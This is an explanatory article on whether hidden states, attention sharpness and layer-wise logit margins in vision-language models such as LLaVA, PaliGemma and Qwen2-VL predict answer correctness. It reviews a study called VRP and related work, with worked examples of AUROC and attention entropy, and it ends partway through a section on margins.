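# Reading answer correctness from hidden states and layer-wise margins in language and vision-language models

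## What it means to read correctness from inside a model

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, and a vision-language model does the same with input that includes an image. Both can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so researchers have looked inside the network for signs of whether an answer is correct. A model computes many intermediate numbers before it produces each piece of text. If those numbers differ in some regular way between right and wrong answers, someone with access to them could pick out the answers that need checking. A readout is any quantity that researchers compute from a model's internals to predict whether its answer is correct.

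*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compares several possible signals of answer correctness in three small vision-language models: how sharply the model's attention focuses on parts of the image, how far one answer leads its rivals at each stage of processing, where the internal vectors lie relative to directions learned from examples, and which few units near the end of the network matter most. The study, called the VLM Reliability Probe (VRP), found that attention sharpness was nearly useless and the other signals were informative. Interpreting this result requires some knowledge of how these models work, what "correct" refers to, and what the reported scores measure.

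### From an image and a question to an answer

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, is a convenient example because its parts are simple. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a small network that connects an image encoder, CLIP, to a language model, Vicuna. The encoder divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side. It produces one vector (a list of numbers) per patch, for a total of 576 (*Imp*, 2024). The connecting network converts each vector to the length that Vicuna uses for words. These projected image tokens then join the question's tokens (words or fragments of words, each with its own vector) in a single sequence.

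Vicuna is a decoder, a stack of 32 layers that predicts the next token. At every position in the sequence it keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers, and each layer changes that vector in two steps. Attention lets a position draw in information from other positions, in proportion to a set of weights that add up to one. The weights that run from the answer's position to the image patches form an attention map, which people often display as a heat map over the picture. An MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, or small feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. Leaving out some normalization steps, the arithmetic is:

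a = h + Attention(h)

h_next = a + MLP(a)

Each layer adds its output to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. On a yes/no question, the model's answer is whichever of "Yes" and "No" has the higher logit. For longer answers, the model appends each chosen token to its input and runs again.

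A text-only model lacks the encoder and the connector but is otherwise the same, so methods for reading hidden states, most of them developed on text, carry over to vision-language models with little change. Attention over image patches, however, has no direct counterpart in text. A vision-language model can also go wrong because its encoder misses something plainly visible in the picture.

The other two models in the VRP study follow the same plan.

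| Model | Image encoder | Connector | Image tokens | Decoder layers | Length of hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | two-layer MLP | 576 | 32 | 4,096 |
| PaliGemma-3B | SigLIP | one linear layer | 256 at 224 × 224 pixels | 18 | 2,048 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | vision transformer, 675 million parameters | MLP that merges 2 × 2 blocks of patches | varies; 66 at 224 × 224 pixels | 28 | 3,584 |

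Mann and colleagues call LLaVA a "late-fusion" model and the other two "early-fusion", and they list Qwen2-VL as having no connector, but the developers' descriptions show less contrast. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-VL*, describe a separate image encoder and a merging network, much as in LLaVA. In all three models, the image tokens enter the decoder at its first layer, next to the words. One clear difference is that Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, let the image tokens attend to the question. In an ordinary decoder, each position draws only on earlier ones, so image tokens that come before the question cannot take it into account. Mann and colleagues also use the fusion labels in explaining why their three models behave differently, but the labels are a weak basis for that explanation. Because image and text share one sequence, the study's term "cross-attention"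 refers to the part of the decoder's own attention that runs from answer positions to image positions.

### Four things a readout can predict

Papers on this subject use words such as "truth", "correctness" and "confidence" for at least four different targets. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the VRP project, reports a case that shows how these targets differ. When asked how many baseball players were in a photograph of three, LLaVA answered "Four" and gave that token a probability of 92%.

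One possible target is the truth of a supplied statement. A researcher gives the model a statement such as "There are three players in the picture" and checks whether the hidden states mark it as true. The label is the same for every model, whatever the model would have answered itself. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) works on this target and adds a third class for statements that are neither true nor false. A model's hidden states may well separate true from false statements written by someone else, even when the model gets the answer wrong itself. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested the connection by applying classifiers trained on factual statements to question-and-answer pairs. In one trial, the classifier accepted about 80% of the answers sampled from a model, and 64% of the accepted answers were right, which makes it somewhat useful as a filter but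 still lets through many errors.

The VRP study uses a different target, the correctness of the model's own answer. "Four" does not match the reference answer, so the correctness label is 0. A model that answered "Three" to the same question would get a label of 1. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) use the term "answer correctness", but they measure the truth of supplied answers, since they place each benchmark answer after the question themselves and then compare the hidden states.

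A readout can also be designed to predict success before the answer begins. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used hidden states at the last token of the question to predict whether the coming answer would be right. In the baseball case the label is still 0, but the model has not yet written "Four", so the prediction can rely only on what the model's state reflects about the question, including how hard it is.

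Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, so each question has a single fixed outcome. With random sampling, the outcome can vary between runs. Mann and colleagues note that on counting questions like this one, LLaVA often switches between "Four" and "Three" when they sample several answers. If it answered "Three" in four runs out of ten, its success rate would be 0.4, and the label from any one run would depend partly on chance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats several definitions of success as separate targets, including whether the single most probable answer is right, whether the majority answer of five samples is right, and whether at least one of five samples is right.

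Confidence is the fourth target, and in the example it is 92%. A model can be confident and wrong. This also happens in text-only models, where *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes confident wrong answers to questions about popular misconceptions. Confidence can mean either the probability that the model assigns to its answer or the confidence it states when asked. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted correctness. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a related result from Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction in hidden states that tracks accuracy is nearly orthogonal to the one that tracks stated confidence. A classifier that predicts one of these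 well may therefore predict the other poorly.

### Probes, AUROC and correlation

Most of the work on hidden states relies on probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input while the model itself stays frozen. In the usual form, which *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) writes out for multiple-choice questions, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

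score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions, stores the hidden states, labels each answer 1 or 0, and adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels. For LLaVA, w has 4,096 entries. With only a few hundred training answers, a probe of that size can almost always separate right from wrong perfectly, even if it has found nothing that generalizes, so only its performance on answers outside the training set counts as evidence. Good performance there means that the hidden state contains information about correctness in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but it does not show that the model uses that information.

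The usual measure of performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is easy to compute by hand for a small invented set:

| Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes |
| B | 0.85 | no |
| C | 0.80 | yes |
| D | 0.60 | yes |
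| E | 0.40 | no |
| F | 0.30 | no |

Three correct answers and three wrong ones make nine pairs. A outscores all three wrong answers, which gives three wins. C and D each outscore E and F but score below B, which adds four more wins, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half a win.

The VRP study also reports point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two variables is always 0 or 1. It equals the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores and multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that are correct. In the table, the averages are 0.783 and 0.517, the standard deviation is 0.238 and p is one half, so the correlation is about 0.56. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, which corresponds to an AUROC of around 0.5. The same six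 answers have an AUROC of 0.78, and the correlation is lower only because the two measures use different scales.

Published figures vary considerably with the choice of target. Kumaran found that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 across four models and two benchmarks, while the models' stated confidence on a worded scale reached 0.53 to 0.65. Using one small mathematics model and a single set of questions, Lugoloobi and colleagues obtained 0.84 when success meant that the model's most probable answer was right, and 0.76 when it meant that the majority answer of five was right.

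AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC does not make a score a probability. A score is calibrated if, among the answers that receive about 0.8, about 80% are correct. If every score in the table were ten times smaller, the AUROC would still be 0.78, but each answer would have a score below 0.1 even though half of them are correct. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do not convert their readout into a probability, since doing so would leave the AUROC unchanged. Conversely, a score of 0.5 for all six answers would match the true success rate, but the AUROC would be only 0.5 because correct and incorrect answers would have the same score.

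When someone uses a readout's score to decide which answers to accept, the share of accepted answers that are correct depends on how hard the questions are, even if the readout ranks answers equally well. Suppose a cut-off accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On questions the model gets right half the time, 90% of the accepted answers are correct. On harder questions, which it gets right one time in ten, only half are correct.

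### The design of the VRP study

The study's best-known figures come from POPE, a benchmark that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. It tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image. Each question has the form "Is there a chair in the image?", and the standard version has six questions about each of 500 photographs, three with the answer "Yes" and three with the answer "No". In the adversarial version, the absent objects are those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, such as a fork when the photograph shows a dining table without one. Because half the correct answers are "No", a model that always answers "Yes" scores only 50%. The original LLaVA answered "Yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions and got 51% of them right.

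POPE takes its labels from an older image collection, and some of those labels are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked all 500 images. Of the questions labelled "Yes", 9.3% should have been "No" and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the "No" questions in the adversarial version, 2.2% had wrong labels and 7.3% were ambiguous. In a balanced set, about 6% of labels would be wrong and 11% ambiguous. With corrected labels and the ambiguous questions removed, PaliGemma's average error rate across the three versions of POPE fell from 12.9% to 7.7%. Label errors also make the correctness label wrong. A model that rightly says "No" to a mislabelled question receives a 0, and a readout that ranks that answer highly is penalized for it.

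Mann and colleagues tested attention on 3,090 items: 1,000 adversarial POPE questions, 90 open-ended prompts from LLaVA-Bench, and 2,000 questions of their own, half about counting and half about spatial relations. They also drew 5,000 questions each from VQAv2, which covers everyday scenes, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. For each question they recorded attention weights, the hidden state at every layer, and the probability of the answer, and they sampled ten further answers to measure how often the model's answers agreed. They compared every signal with the same label, 1 if the model's answer was correct and 0 if not. This is a strength of the design, since differences between signals cannot come from different definitions of correctness.

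The data for the probes were split into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The layer to read was chosen on the validation set, and the test set was used once. The companion paper, which covers the same three models and repeats many of the same figures, reports an 80/20 split instead. The discrepancy matters because picking the layer by test score makes a probe look better than it is. The test sets are also small. A fifth of the POPE questions is 200, and Qwen2-VL, which answers 87.4% of POPE correctly, would get only about 25 of those wrong. The AUROC would depend heavily on those few errors.

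The study's central claim is that, in open vision-language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, hidden states, the growth of the answer's lead across layers, and small groups of late units indicate correctness better than the sharpness of attention does. Mann and colleagues limit the claim to that range and say the result might differ in larger models, closed models, and designs that join image and text more tightly. All three of their models date from 2023 or 2024, and designs have since changed. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the later Qwen3-VL feeds image features from several depths of the encoder into matching layers of the decoder, so visual information no longer enters only at the decoder's input. Correctness may therefore become readable at a different layer in Qwen2-VL's successors than it does in Qwen2-VL.

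## Whether sharp attention signals a correct answer

An attention heat map laid over a photograph seems to show which part of the image a model used to answer a question, so it is natural to trust the answer more when the bright area sits tightly on the relevant object. Mann and colleagues call this idea the attention-confidence assumption. It holds that an answer is more likely to be correct when attention concentrates on the relevant part of the image than when it is scattered. If the assumption held, ranking a model's answers by the sharpness of their attention maps would place most of the errors at the scattered end.

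The assumption that sharp attention signals a correct answer goes further than two other claims about attention. One is that attention is causally necessary, meaning that a model answers worse when it cannot use the patches it attends to. The other is that the model attends to the right region, such as the dog when the question is about the dog. A model could need the dog's patches and attend to them every time, and still be wrong about whether the dog has a collar.

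In an earlier, related debate about text models, Jain and Wallace's *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019) showed that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019) that the conclusion depends on what one requires of an explanation. Both papers were about why a model gave its answer. Measurement can settle the narrower question of whether sharp attention predicts a correct answer.

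### Entropy and component count

Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute separate sets of weights side by side. LLaVA has 32 in every layer. To get one map per layer, Mann and colleagues average the weights over all heads and over all the tokens of the answer, then rescale them so that the weights on the image patches add up to one. If m_s is the weight on patch s, the spatial entropy of the map is:

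H = −Σ m_s ln(m_s)

Suppose an image has only four patches. If their attention weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the large weight contributes 0.030 to the entropy and each small one contributes 0.046, for a total of about 0.17 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). If the four weights are equal, the entropy is 1.39 nats, the highest possible for four patches. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of patches, which is about 1.2 in the sharp case and exactly 4 in the even one. For LLaVA's 576 patches, the maximum entropy is 6.36 nats.

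The secondary-component count measures how fragmented the attention is. Mann and colleagues keep the patches that make up the top 30% of the attention and count the groups of patches that touch along an edge. They then subtract one, so a count of zero means the attention has a single focus. In the photograph of three baseball players, LLaVA's attention formed three groups, so the count is two.

The two measures can give different results. If two patches share the attention equally, the entropy is 0.69 nats wherever they are, but the count is zero when they are neighbours and one when they are apart. Neither measure depends on what the patches show, so moving the weight of 0.97 from the dog to the sky leaves both unchanged.

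### Results on 3,090 items

On the pooled set of 3,090 items, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the component count (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). These intervals are consistent with at most a tiny linear relation, since a correlation of magnitude 0.047 would explain only about 0.2% of the variance in correctness. Counting components with a different clustering method changed the correlation by at most 0.011. On POPE alone, the sharpness measures had an AUROC of 0.503 for LLaVA, 0.505 for PaliGemma and 0.501 for Qwen2-VL.

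To look for a signal that these simple measures might have missed, Mann and colleagues first restricted the analysis to the heads that contribute most directly to the answer's logit. The best R², the share of variance in correctness that the attention features account for, was 0.008 for LLaVA, 0.007 for Qwen2-VL and 0.080 for PaliGemma. They treat all three as negligible, but 0.080 corresponds to a weak correlation of about 0.28. However, 0.080 is the highest value they found for PaliGemma, so it probably overstates the relation.

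Next they used the correctness labels to train a classifier, which combined two decision-tree methods, on 11 attention features. Its accuracy was 53% for LLaVA, 55% for PaliGemma and 52% for Qwen2-VL, which they call near chance for balanced labels. But the labels are not naturally balanced. LLaVA answered 67.6% of its questions correctly and PaliGemma 78.6%, so always predicting "correct" would be more accurate than the classifier for both models. Unless the study balanced the classes first, these accuracies are hard to interpret, and the AUROC figures are better evidence.

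A larger network, given LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers (18,432 numbers per question), reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE. This is far above chance but well below the 0.956 of the study's best hidden-state probe. The score may underestimate what the maps contain, because the network's first layer alone has almost 19 million weights and POPE supplied at most 1,000 questions to train and test it on. The result shows that attention maps carry some information about correctness, but that information may not come from sharpness, because the maps also show which patches received attention at each layer.

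Mann and colleagues tested whether attention is causally necessary by masking the 30% of image patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They report no comparison with masking randomly chosen patches, and hiding that much of an image would probably lower accuracy whichever part was hidden. The result therefore shows that the models use the image, but not that the most attended patches matter more than others.

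Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) provide better evidence of causal need in *What's in the Image?*, where they blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens. They asked InternVL2-76B, a much larger vision-language model, to describe 80 photographs, and scored each description by how well its list of objects matched the unmodified model's list, with 1 as a perfect match. When the words of the description could not attend to the image directly, the score was still 0.4, because the request tokens ("describe the image") had already gathered information from the image. When the request tokens could not attend to the image, the score fell to zero. Most of the useful information moved between tokens in the middle layers, and blocking attention only from layer 40 onward had hardly any effect.

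These findings also show that the VRP measurements are incomplete. Mann and colleagues recorded attention from the answer's tokens to the image, which misses any visual information the question's tokens had already collected. On a yes/no question, where the answer is a single word, much of the visual information could reach the answer through the question's tokens.

### How opposite patterns can cancel

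A correlation near zero can mean that sharpness is irrelevant, or that it matters in opposite ways on different questions. Mann and colleagues favour the second explanation. They inspected 100 of LLaVA's failures on POPE and found that in about 15% of them attention was sharp and on the right object. In one, the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair. In about 22% of correct answers, attention was scattered, with an entropy above 4.5 nats, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over more than about 90 patches. Most of these answers were to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

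Such cases could cancel out. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about single objects and 100 about whole scenes, and its attention is sharp on half of each set.

| Type of question | Correct with sharp attention | Correct with scattered attention | Correlation of sharpness with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.31 |
| Whole scene | 25 of 50 | 40 of 50 | −0.31 |
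| Both together | 65 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0 |

Someone who knew the type of question could make some use of sharpness here, even though the pooled correlation is exactly zero.

The study's results do not establish that this happened. It found sharp attention in 15% of failures, but that figure means little without the share of correct answers that also had sharp attention. If that share was also 15%, sharpness would be unrelated to correctness. The rainy-day question also cannot come from POPE, which asks only about objects, so cancellation between types of question cannot explain why the AUROC was about 0.50 on POPE alone.

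Opposite effects could still cancel out within POPE. Sharp attention might accompany correct answers when the object is present. When the object is absent, there is no right region to attend to, and sharp attention might accompany false "Yes" answers if the model focuses on something that resembles the object. Computing the AUROC separately for present and absent objects would test this.

Pooling across models is also a problem because the maximum entropy depends on the number of patches. It is 6.36 nats for LLaVA's 576 patches, 5.55 for PaliGemma's 256, and 4.19 for Qwen2-VL when it uses 66. An entropy that counts as scattered for one model would be impossible for another, so mixing raw entropies adds variation unrelated to whether an answer is right. The separate results on POPE do not have this flaw.

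### Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

Sharpness might also fail as a signal because what matters is whether attention falls where the evidence is. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail because they miss the evidence or because they do not use it. They used questions for which people had drawn boxes around the part of the image that contains the answer. The questions came from four datasets that require reading text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics.

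In LLaVA-1.5-7B, early layers attended mostly to the question, and later layers gave a larger share of attention to the image. The first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, while layers from about 16 onward focused on small regions. Liu and colleagues then compared right and wrong answers from LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma models. In both groups, deeper layers gave the boxed evidence much more attention than the rest of the image. They use "seeing but not believing" to describe cases where a model attends to the evidence but still answers wrongly. In one such case, the model attended to the correct text but answered with a product name that often appears with the brand in question.

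They measured the accuracy of this localization with a different kind of AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patch inside the box receives more attention than one outside it. This measures how well attention finds the evidence, but doesn't directly measure whether the answer is correct. They averaged it over all layers, and then over the best tenth of them.

| Model | AUROC for finding evidence, all layers | AUROC, best layers | Best layers |
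|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 14, 15, 17, 19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.80 | 0.89 | 18, 22, 24 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 17, 19, 21, 23 |

If a model finds the evidence but does not use it, making the evidence more prominent should help. Liu and colleagues averaged the attention maps from the best layers, removed isolated bright patches, smoothed the result and used it to darken the image outside the remaining bright areas. The model then answered the question again from the altered image. Across eight models, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 5.67 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

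However, the largest gain, LLaVA-NeXT's, is weak evidence for the explanation. Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models used too much memory, so the highlighting for all four came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-NeXT's improvement shows that it benefits from highlighting based on another model's attention, but not that it had located the evidence itself. The general result still holds, because the four models that used attention from their own family gained about 5.5 points on average. The prompt for the highlighted images also added an instruction to use only words from the picture. That instruction alone could improve exact matches on reading tasks, although leaving out the smoothing step lowered scores by 5.1 points, which suggests that the quality of the highlighting mattered.

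*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports a similar dissociation in image descriptions. In four models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of attention going to the image was nearly the same whether the model named a real object or one that was not there. In both cases, the attention maps converged on specific regions. The hidden states at the attended patches decoded to a matching word when the object was real, but usually did not when it was absent.

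Masking the attended regions in that study separated two kinds of error, either of which could occur with a sharp attention map. In the first, the model misread the patches it attended to. A model that reported a handbag had attended to folds in clothing, and it stopped reporting the handbag when those patches were hidden. In the second, the setting suggested the object and the patches had little to do with it. A model that reported a microwave in a kitchen had attended to a region that decoded as "vent". In cases like this, the invented object persisted after masking, while attention often drifted elsewhere.

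Attention can be sharper in layers where it localizes objects less well. Kaduri and colleagues found that maps from early and late layers concentrated on a few positions with no evident meaning, while maps from the more useful middle layers were more spread out. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) found that from layer 10 to layer 25, more than 55% of the attention on the image fell within the named object's region. The share was highest at layer 15, where attention was also more spread out than in most other layers. If this pattern is general, some of the lowest entropies in the VRP data may come from attention concentrated on a few irrelevant patches.

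One of the VRP study's examples fits that description. PaliGemma answered "No" when asked whether a dog on a surfboard was wearing a collar, although a red one was plainly visible. Mann and colleagues describe the attention as ideal despite the wrong answer, because the map had a single focus and an entropy of 0.321 nats. By their definition of entropy, however, a value that low means one patch held at least 72% of the attention. A dog would normally cover many patches, so the map may show an outlier patch rather than attention to the dog as a whole. The model also gave its answer a probability of only 54.6%, which was enough to mark the answer as doubtful without the attention map.

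### The symbolic detachment explanation

Mann and colleagues propose a mechanism, which they call symbolic detachment, to explain why sharp attention fails to signal a correct answer. First, attention entropy drops by at least 2 nats in an early layer. The hidden states of the image tokens then barely change for at least half of the network's depth. Finally, the model settles on its words before its attention returns to the image. On this account, the attention map in a later layer is out of date because it reflects what the model perceived many layers earlier.

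LLaVA's entropy fell by about 2.5 nats at layer 2, stayed roughly level for 28 layers, and rose by about 1 nat at the last layer. Its image tokens changed little between layers 5 and 28, then sharply in the final few layers.

An early lock followed by a long stagnation cannot be the general explanation, because sharpness predicts correctness just as poorly in models without this pattern. Mann and colleagues say that PaliGemma does not show symbolic detachment. Its entropy declines steadily, yet its sharpness measures had an AUROC of 0.505 on POPE. In Qwen2-VL, attention sharpens again at layers 17 and 25, and the AUROC was 0.501.

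Even for LLaVA, the evidence does not show that the attention maps are out of date. Each layer computes its attention weights from the current hidden states. Entropy can stay level while attention moves from one object to another, because it does not depend on where the attention falls. The answer's position can also still attend to the image tokens at layer 15 or 20 after those tokens have stabilized. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that it does, since layers 14 to 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B located evidence best, and these are in the middle of the supposed stagnation.

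A simpler account fits all three models. Attention determines which patches contribute information, but a later step can process that information incorrectly, even if it came from only a few patches. This would explain why sharpness is a poor predictor of correctness without assuming a particular order of events across layers.

### What averaging over heads can hide

The VRP study averages the heads' attention maps before computing entropy, so the result can be high even when every head is sharply focused. Suppose one head puts all its attention on a cup and another puts all of it on a table. Each head has an entropy of zero, but their averaged map gives half the weight to each place and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The entropy of an averaged map is never lower than the average entropy of the heads, and the difference reflects how much the heads disagree. With 32 heads, that disagreement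 could hide any signal from the heads' individual sharpness. Averaging over answer tokens has the same effect when attention falls on different parts of the image for different words.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, took the other order. They worked with text-only models, so their maps cover words instead of image patches. For each head and each token they computed a measure of spread:

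spread = 1 − Σ p_j²

Here p_j is the attention weight on token j. In the earlier example with four weights, the spread is 0.06 when attention is sharp and 0.75 when it is even. They averaged the spread over tokens and heads and predicted that answers with a higher average would be wrong more often.

Without training on correctness labels, this score had an average AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets, compared with 0.646 for the entropy of the output tokens, a common measure of a model's uncertainty. The attention score's AUROC ranged from 0.632 on fact verification to 0.879 on mathematics. When Ostmeier and colleagues trained a classifier on the separate values for each head and tested it on the same dataset, the average AUROC rose to 0.867, about the same as for a classifier trained on hidden states.

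They expected a link because the spread measures how far a small change in a head's raw scores would shift its attention. Training should stabilize the heads that handle familiar material, so diffuse attention might indicate an answer that isn't based on well-learned associations. They tested this on OLMo-2-1B, a small model with public training checkpoints. Between checkpoints, spread fell more on questions the model had just learned than on others, as predicted, but the average change was only 0.0035.

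These results contradict any general claim that concentrated attention is unrelated to correctness. They do not overturn the VRP finding, because the attention maps differ. Attention here covers the question, the reasoning and the answer, and most of the models write hundreds of tokens before they answer. Each head can spread its attention over more tokens in a longer text, and models may write more on questions that are hard for them, so part of the signal could be length. The score was strongest on models that reason before answering, at 0.80 to 0.82. It was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, which does not reason first, and output-token entropy worked better for that model. The VRP models also answer without extended reasoning. Recomputing the VRP entropies head by head would show whether averaging hid a similar signal in images.

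### Detectors that measure attention to the image

Several recent detectors of hallucinated objects use attention without relying on the sharpness of a single averaged map. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) defined the visual attention ratio, which is the share of attention that each head in each layer gives to image tokens. *HALMES* (2026) uses this ratio together with attention to the prompt and to the text generated so far. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) still uses entropy but computes it over whole objects instead of patches, so attention spread across one large object no longer counts as scattered. *PAS* (2025) measures attention from an object's name to earlier words of the output, on the reasoning that a model that relies on its own text may be making too little use of the image.

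*Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) is the clearest test of whether attention to the image is related to answer correctness. It covers GLM-4.6V-Flash and two versions of Qwen3-VL, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. Each model answered 300 questions from each of MathVista (mathematics with diagrams), HallusionBench (images altered to mislead) and MMMU-Pro (expert-level science and engineering). Raghu and Pandev recorded the share of attention going to the image at seven points between the first word of reasoning and the last word of the answer.

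Attention to the regions containing the evidence fell as the text grew. By the end, it had dropped by more than half in every combination of model and benchmark, and by 91% in one. At the last word of the answer, attention to the image was lower for wrong answers than for right ones in all nine combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in seven.

During the reasoning, the relation between attention on the image and correctness depended on the task. On HallusionBench, and for GLM on MMMU-Pro, wrong answers had less attention on the image throughout. The averages differed by 0.51 to 1.05 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64 to 0.77 if both groups follow a bell curve of equal width. On MathVista, wrong answers had more attention on the image than right ones at first and less later. These differences offset each other, so the totals over the whole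 reasoning did not differ significantly. Mann and colleagues only inferred this kind of cancellation, whereas here it was measured, though for the amount of attention on the image and not its sharpness.

Raghu and Pandev also average over heads, but only in the six layers that best located evidence in a separate set of images. Those were layers 0 to 5 in the Qwen3-VL models and 15 to 20 in GLM. An average over heads can evidently keep some information about correctness, at least when researchers choose the layers carefully and measure the amount of attention.

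Raghu and Pandev then tested the signal as part of a filter for answers. Their basic filter accepted the 90% of answers with the lowest output entropy. A modified version also rejected the 5% of accepted answers with the least attention on the image, and loosened the entropy threshold to keep the total at 90%. They set up each filter on one benchmark and applied it to another, in 18 combinations. The extra check lowered the error rate among accepted answers in 6 combinations and raised it in the other 12, by up to 1.9 percentage points in either direction. It helped mainly on MMMU-Pro and hurt on MathVista, where a model can read the numbers off a diagram once and do the rest in symbols. To benefit from the check, a monitoring system would have to identify which questions require the model to keep attending to the image.

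## How the margin between answers forms across layers

Attention maps show where a layer draws information from, but not how that information changes the answer. Converting the hidden state at the answer's position into logits after every layer gives a provisional answer at each layer and the margin by which it leads. In the VRP study, this margin predicted correctness better than attention sharpness did. However, the study's version of the margin is calculated using the correct answer, so the comparison is less informative than it looks.

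### Provisional answers from the logit lens

Let h_ℓ be the hidden state after layer ℓ, and let F_k be everything that layer k adds to it. If L is the last layer, W the output matrix and Norm the final normalization, the model's logits are:

logits = W · Norm(h_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + … + F_L)

The logit lens sets all the later additions to zero:

z_ℓ = W · Norm(h_ℓ)

The lens gives the output the model would produce if it stopped after layer ℓ. At the last layer, the lens has no later additions to drop, so it gives the model's actual output.

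The logit lens comes from a 2020 post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the post showed GPT-2's provisional predictions approaching its final one fairly steadily with depth. The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that middle layers already represent tokens in a form the output matrix can decode.

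### The truth margin and the decision margin

Mann and colleagues use the lens to compute a truth margin, the logit of the reference answer y* minus the highest logit of any other token:

M_ℓ = z_ℓ(y*) − max z_ℓ(y), over all y ≠ y*

For answers longer than one token, they take the first meaningful token of the reference answer as y*.

The decision margin is the gap between the two leading answers, whichever of them is right:

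D_ℓ = z_ℓ(leading answer) − z_ℓ(runner-up)

For yes/no questions, *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses a signed margin, log p(Yes) − log p(No), computed from the model's output. This equals the difference between the two logits, because softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same total.

The two margins can differ. Suppose a photograph contains a chair, the question asks whether there is one, and a model with layers 0 to 31 ends up answering "No".

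| Layer | Logit of "Yes" | Logit of "No" | Highest other token | Truth margin | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 | −3.0 | 0.2 for "Yes" |
| 16 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 for "Yes" |
| 24 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 4.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 for "No" |
| 31 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 for "No" |

At layer 8, the truth margin is negative only because an unrelated token is ahead of both answers. The right answer leads at layer 16 but has lost its lead by layer 24, and the model's final answer is "No", with a probability of 88%. Without knowing whether the photograph contains a chair, someone can compute the decision margin but not the truth margin. They could tell that the leading answer changed between layers 16 and 24, but not whether the change was for the worse.

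### Dividing a change in margin between attention and MLP

The vectors that a layer's attention step and MLP block add to the hidden state are often called writes. Let u be the output matrix's row for "Yes" minus its row for "No". Without the final normalization, the margin of "Yes" over "No" would be u · h, and a layer would change it by:

u · (attention write) + u · (MLP write)

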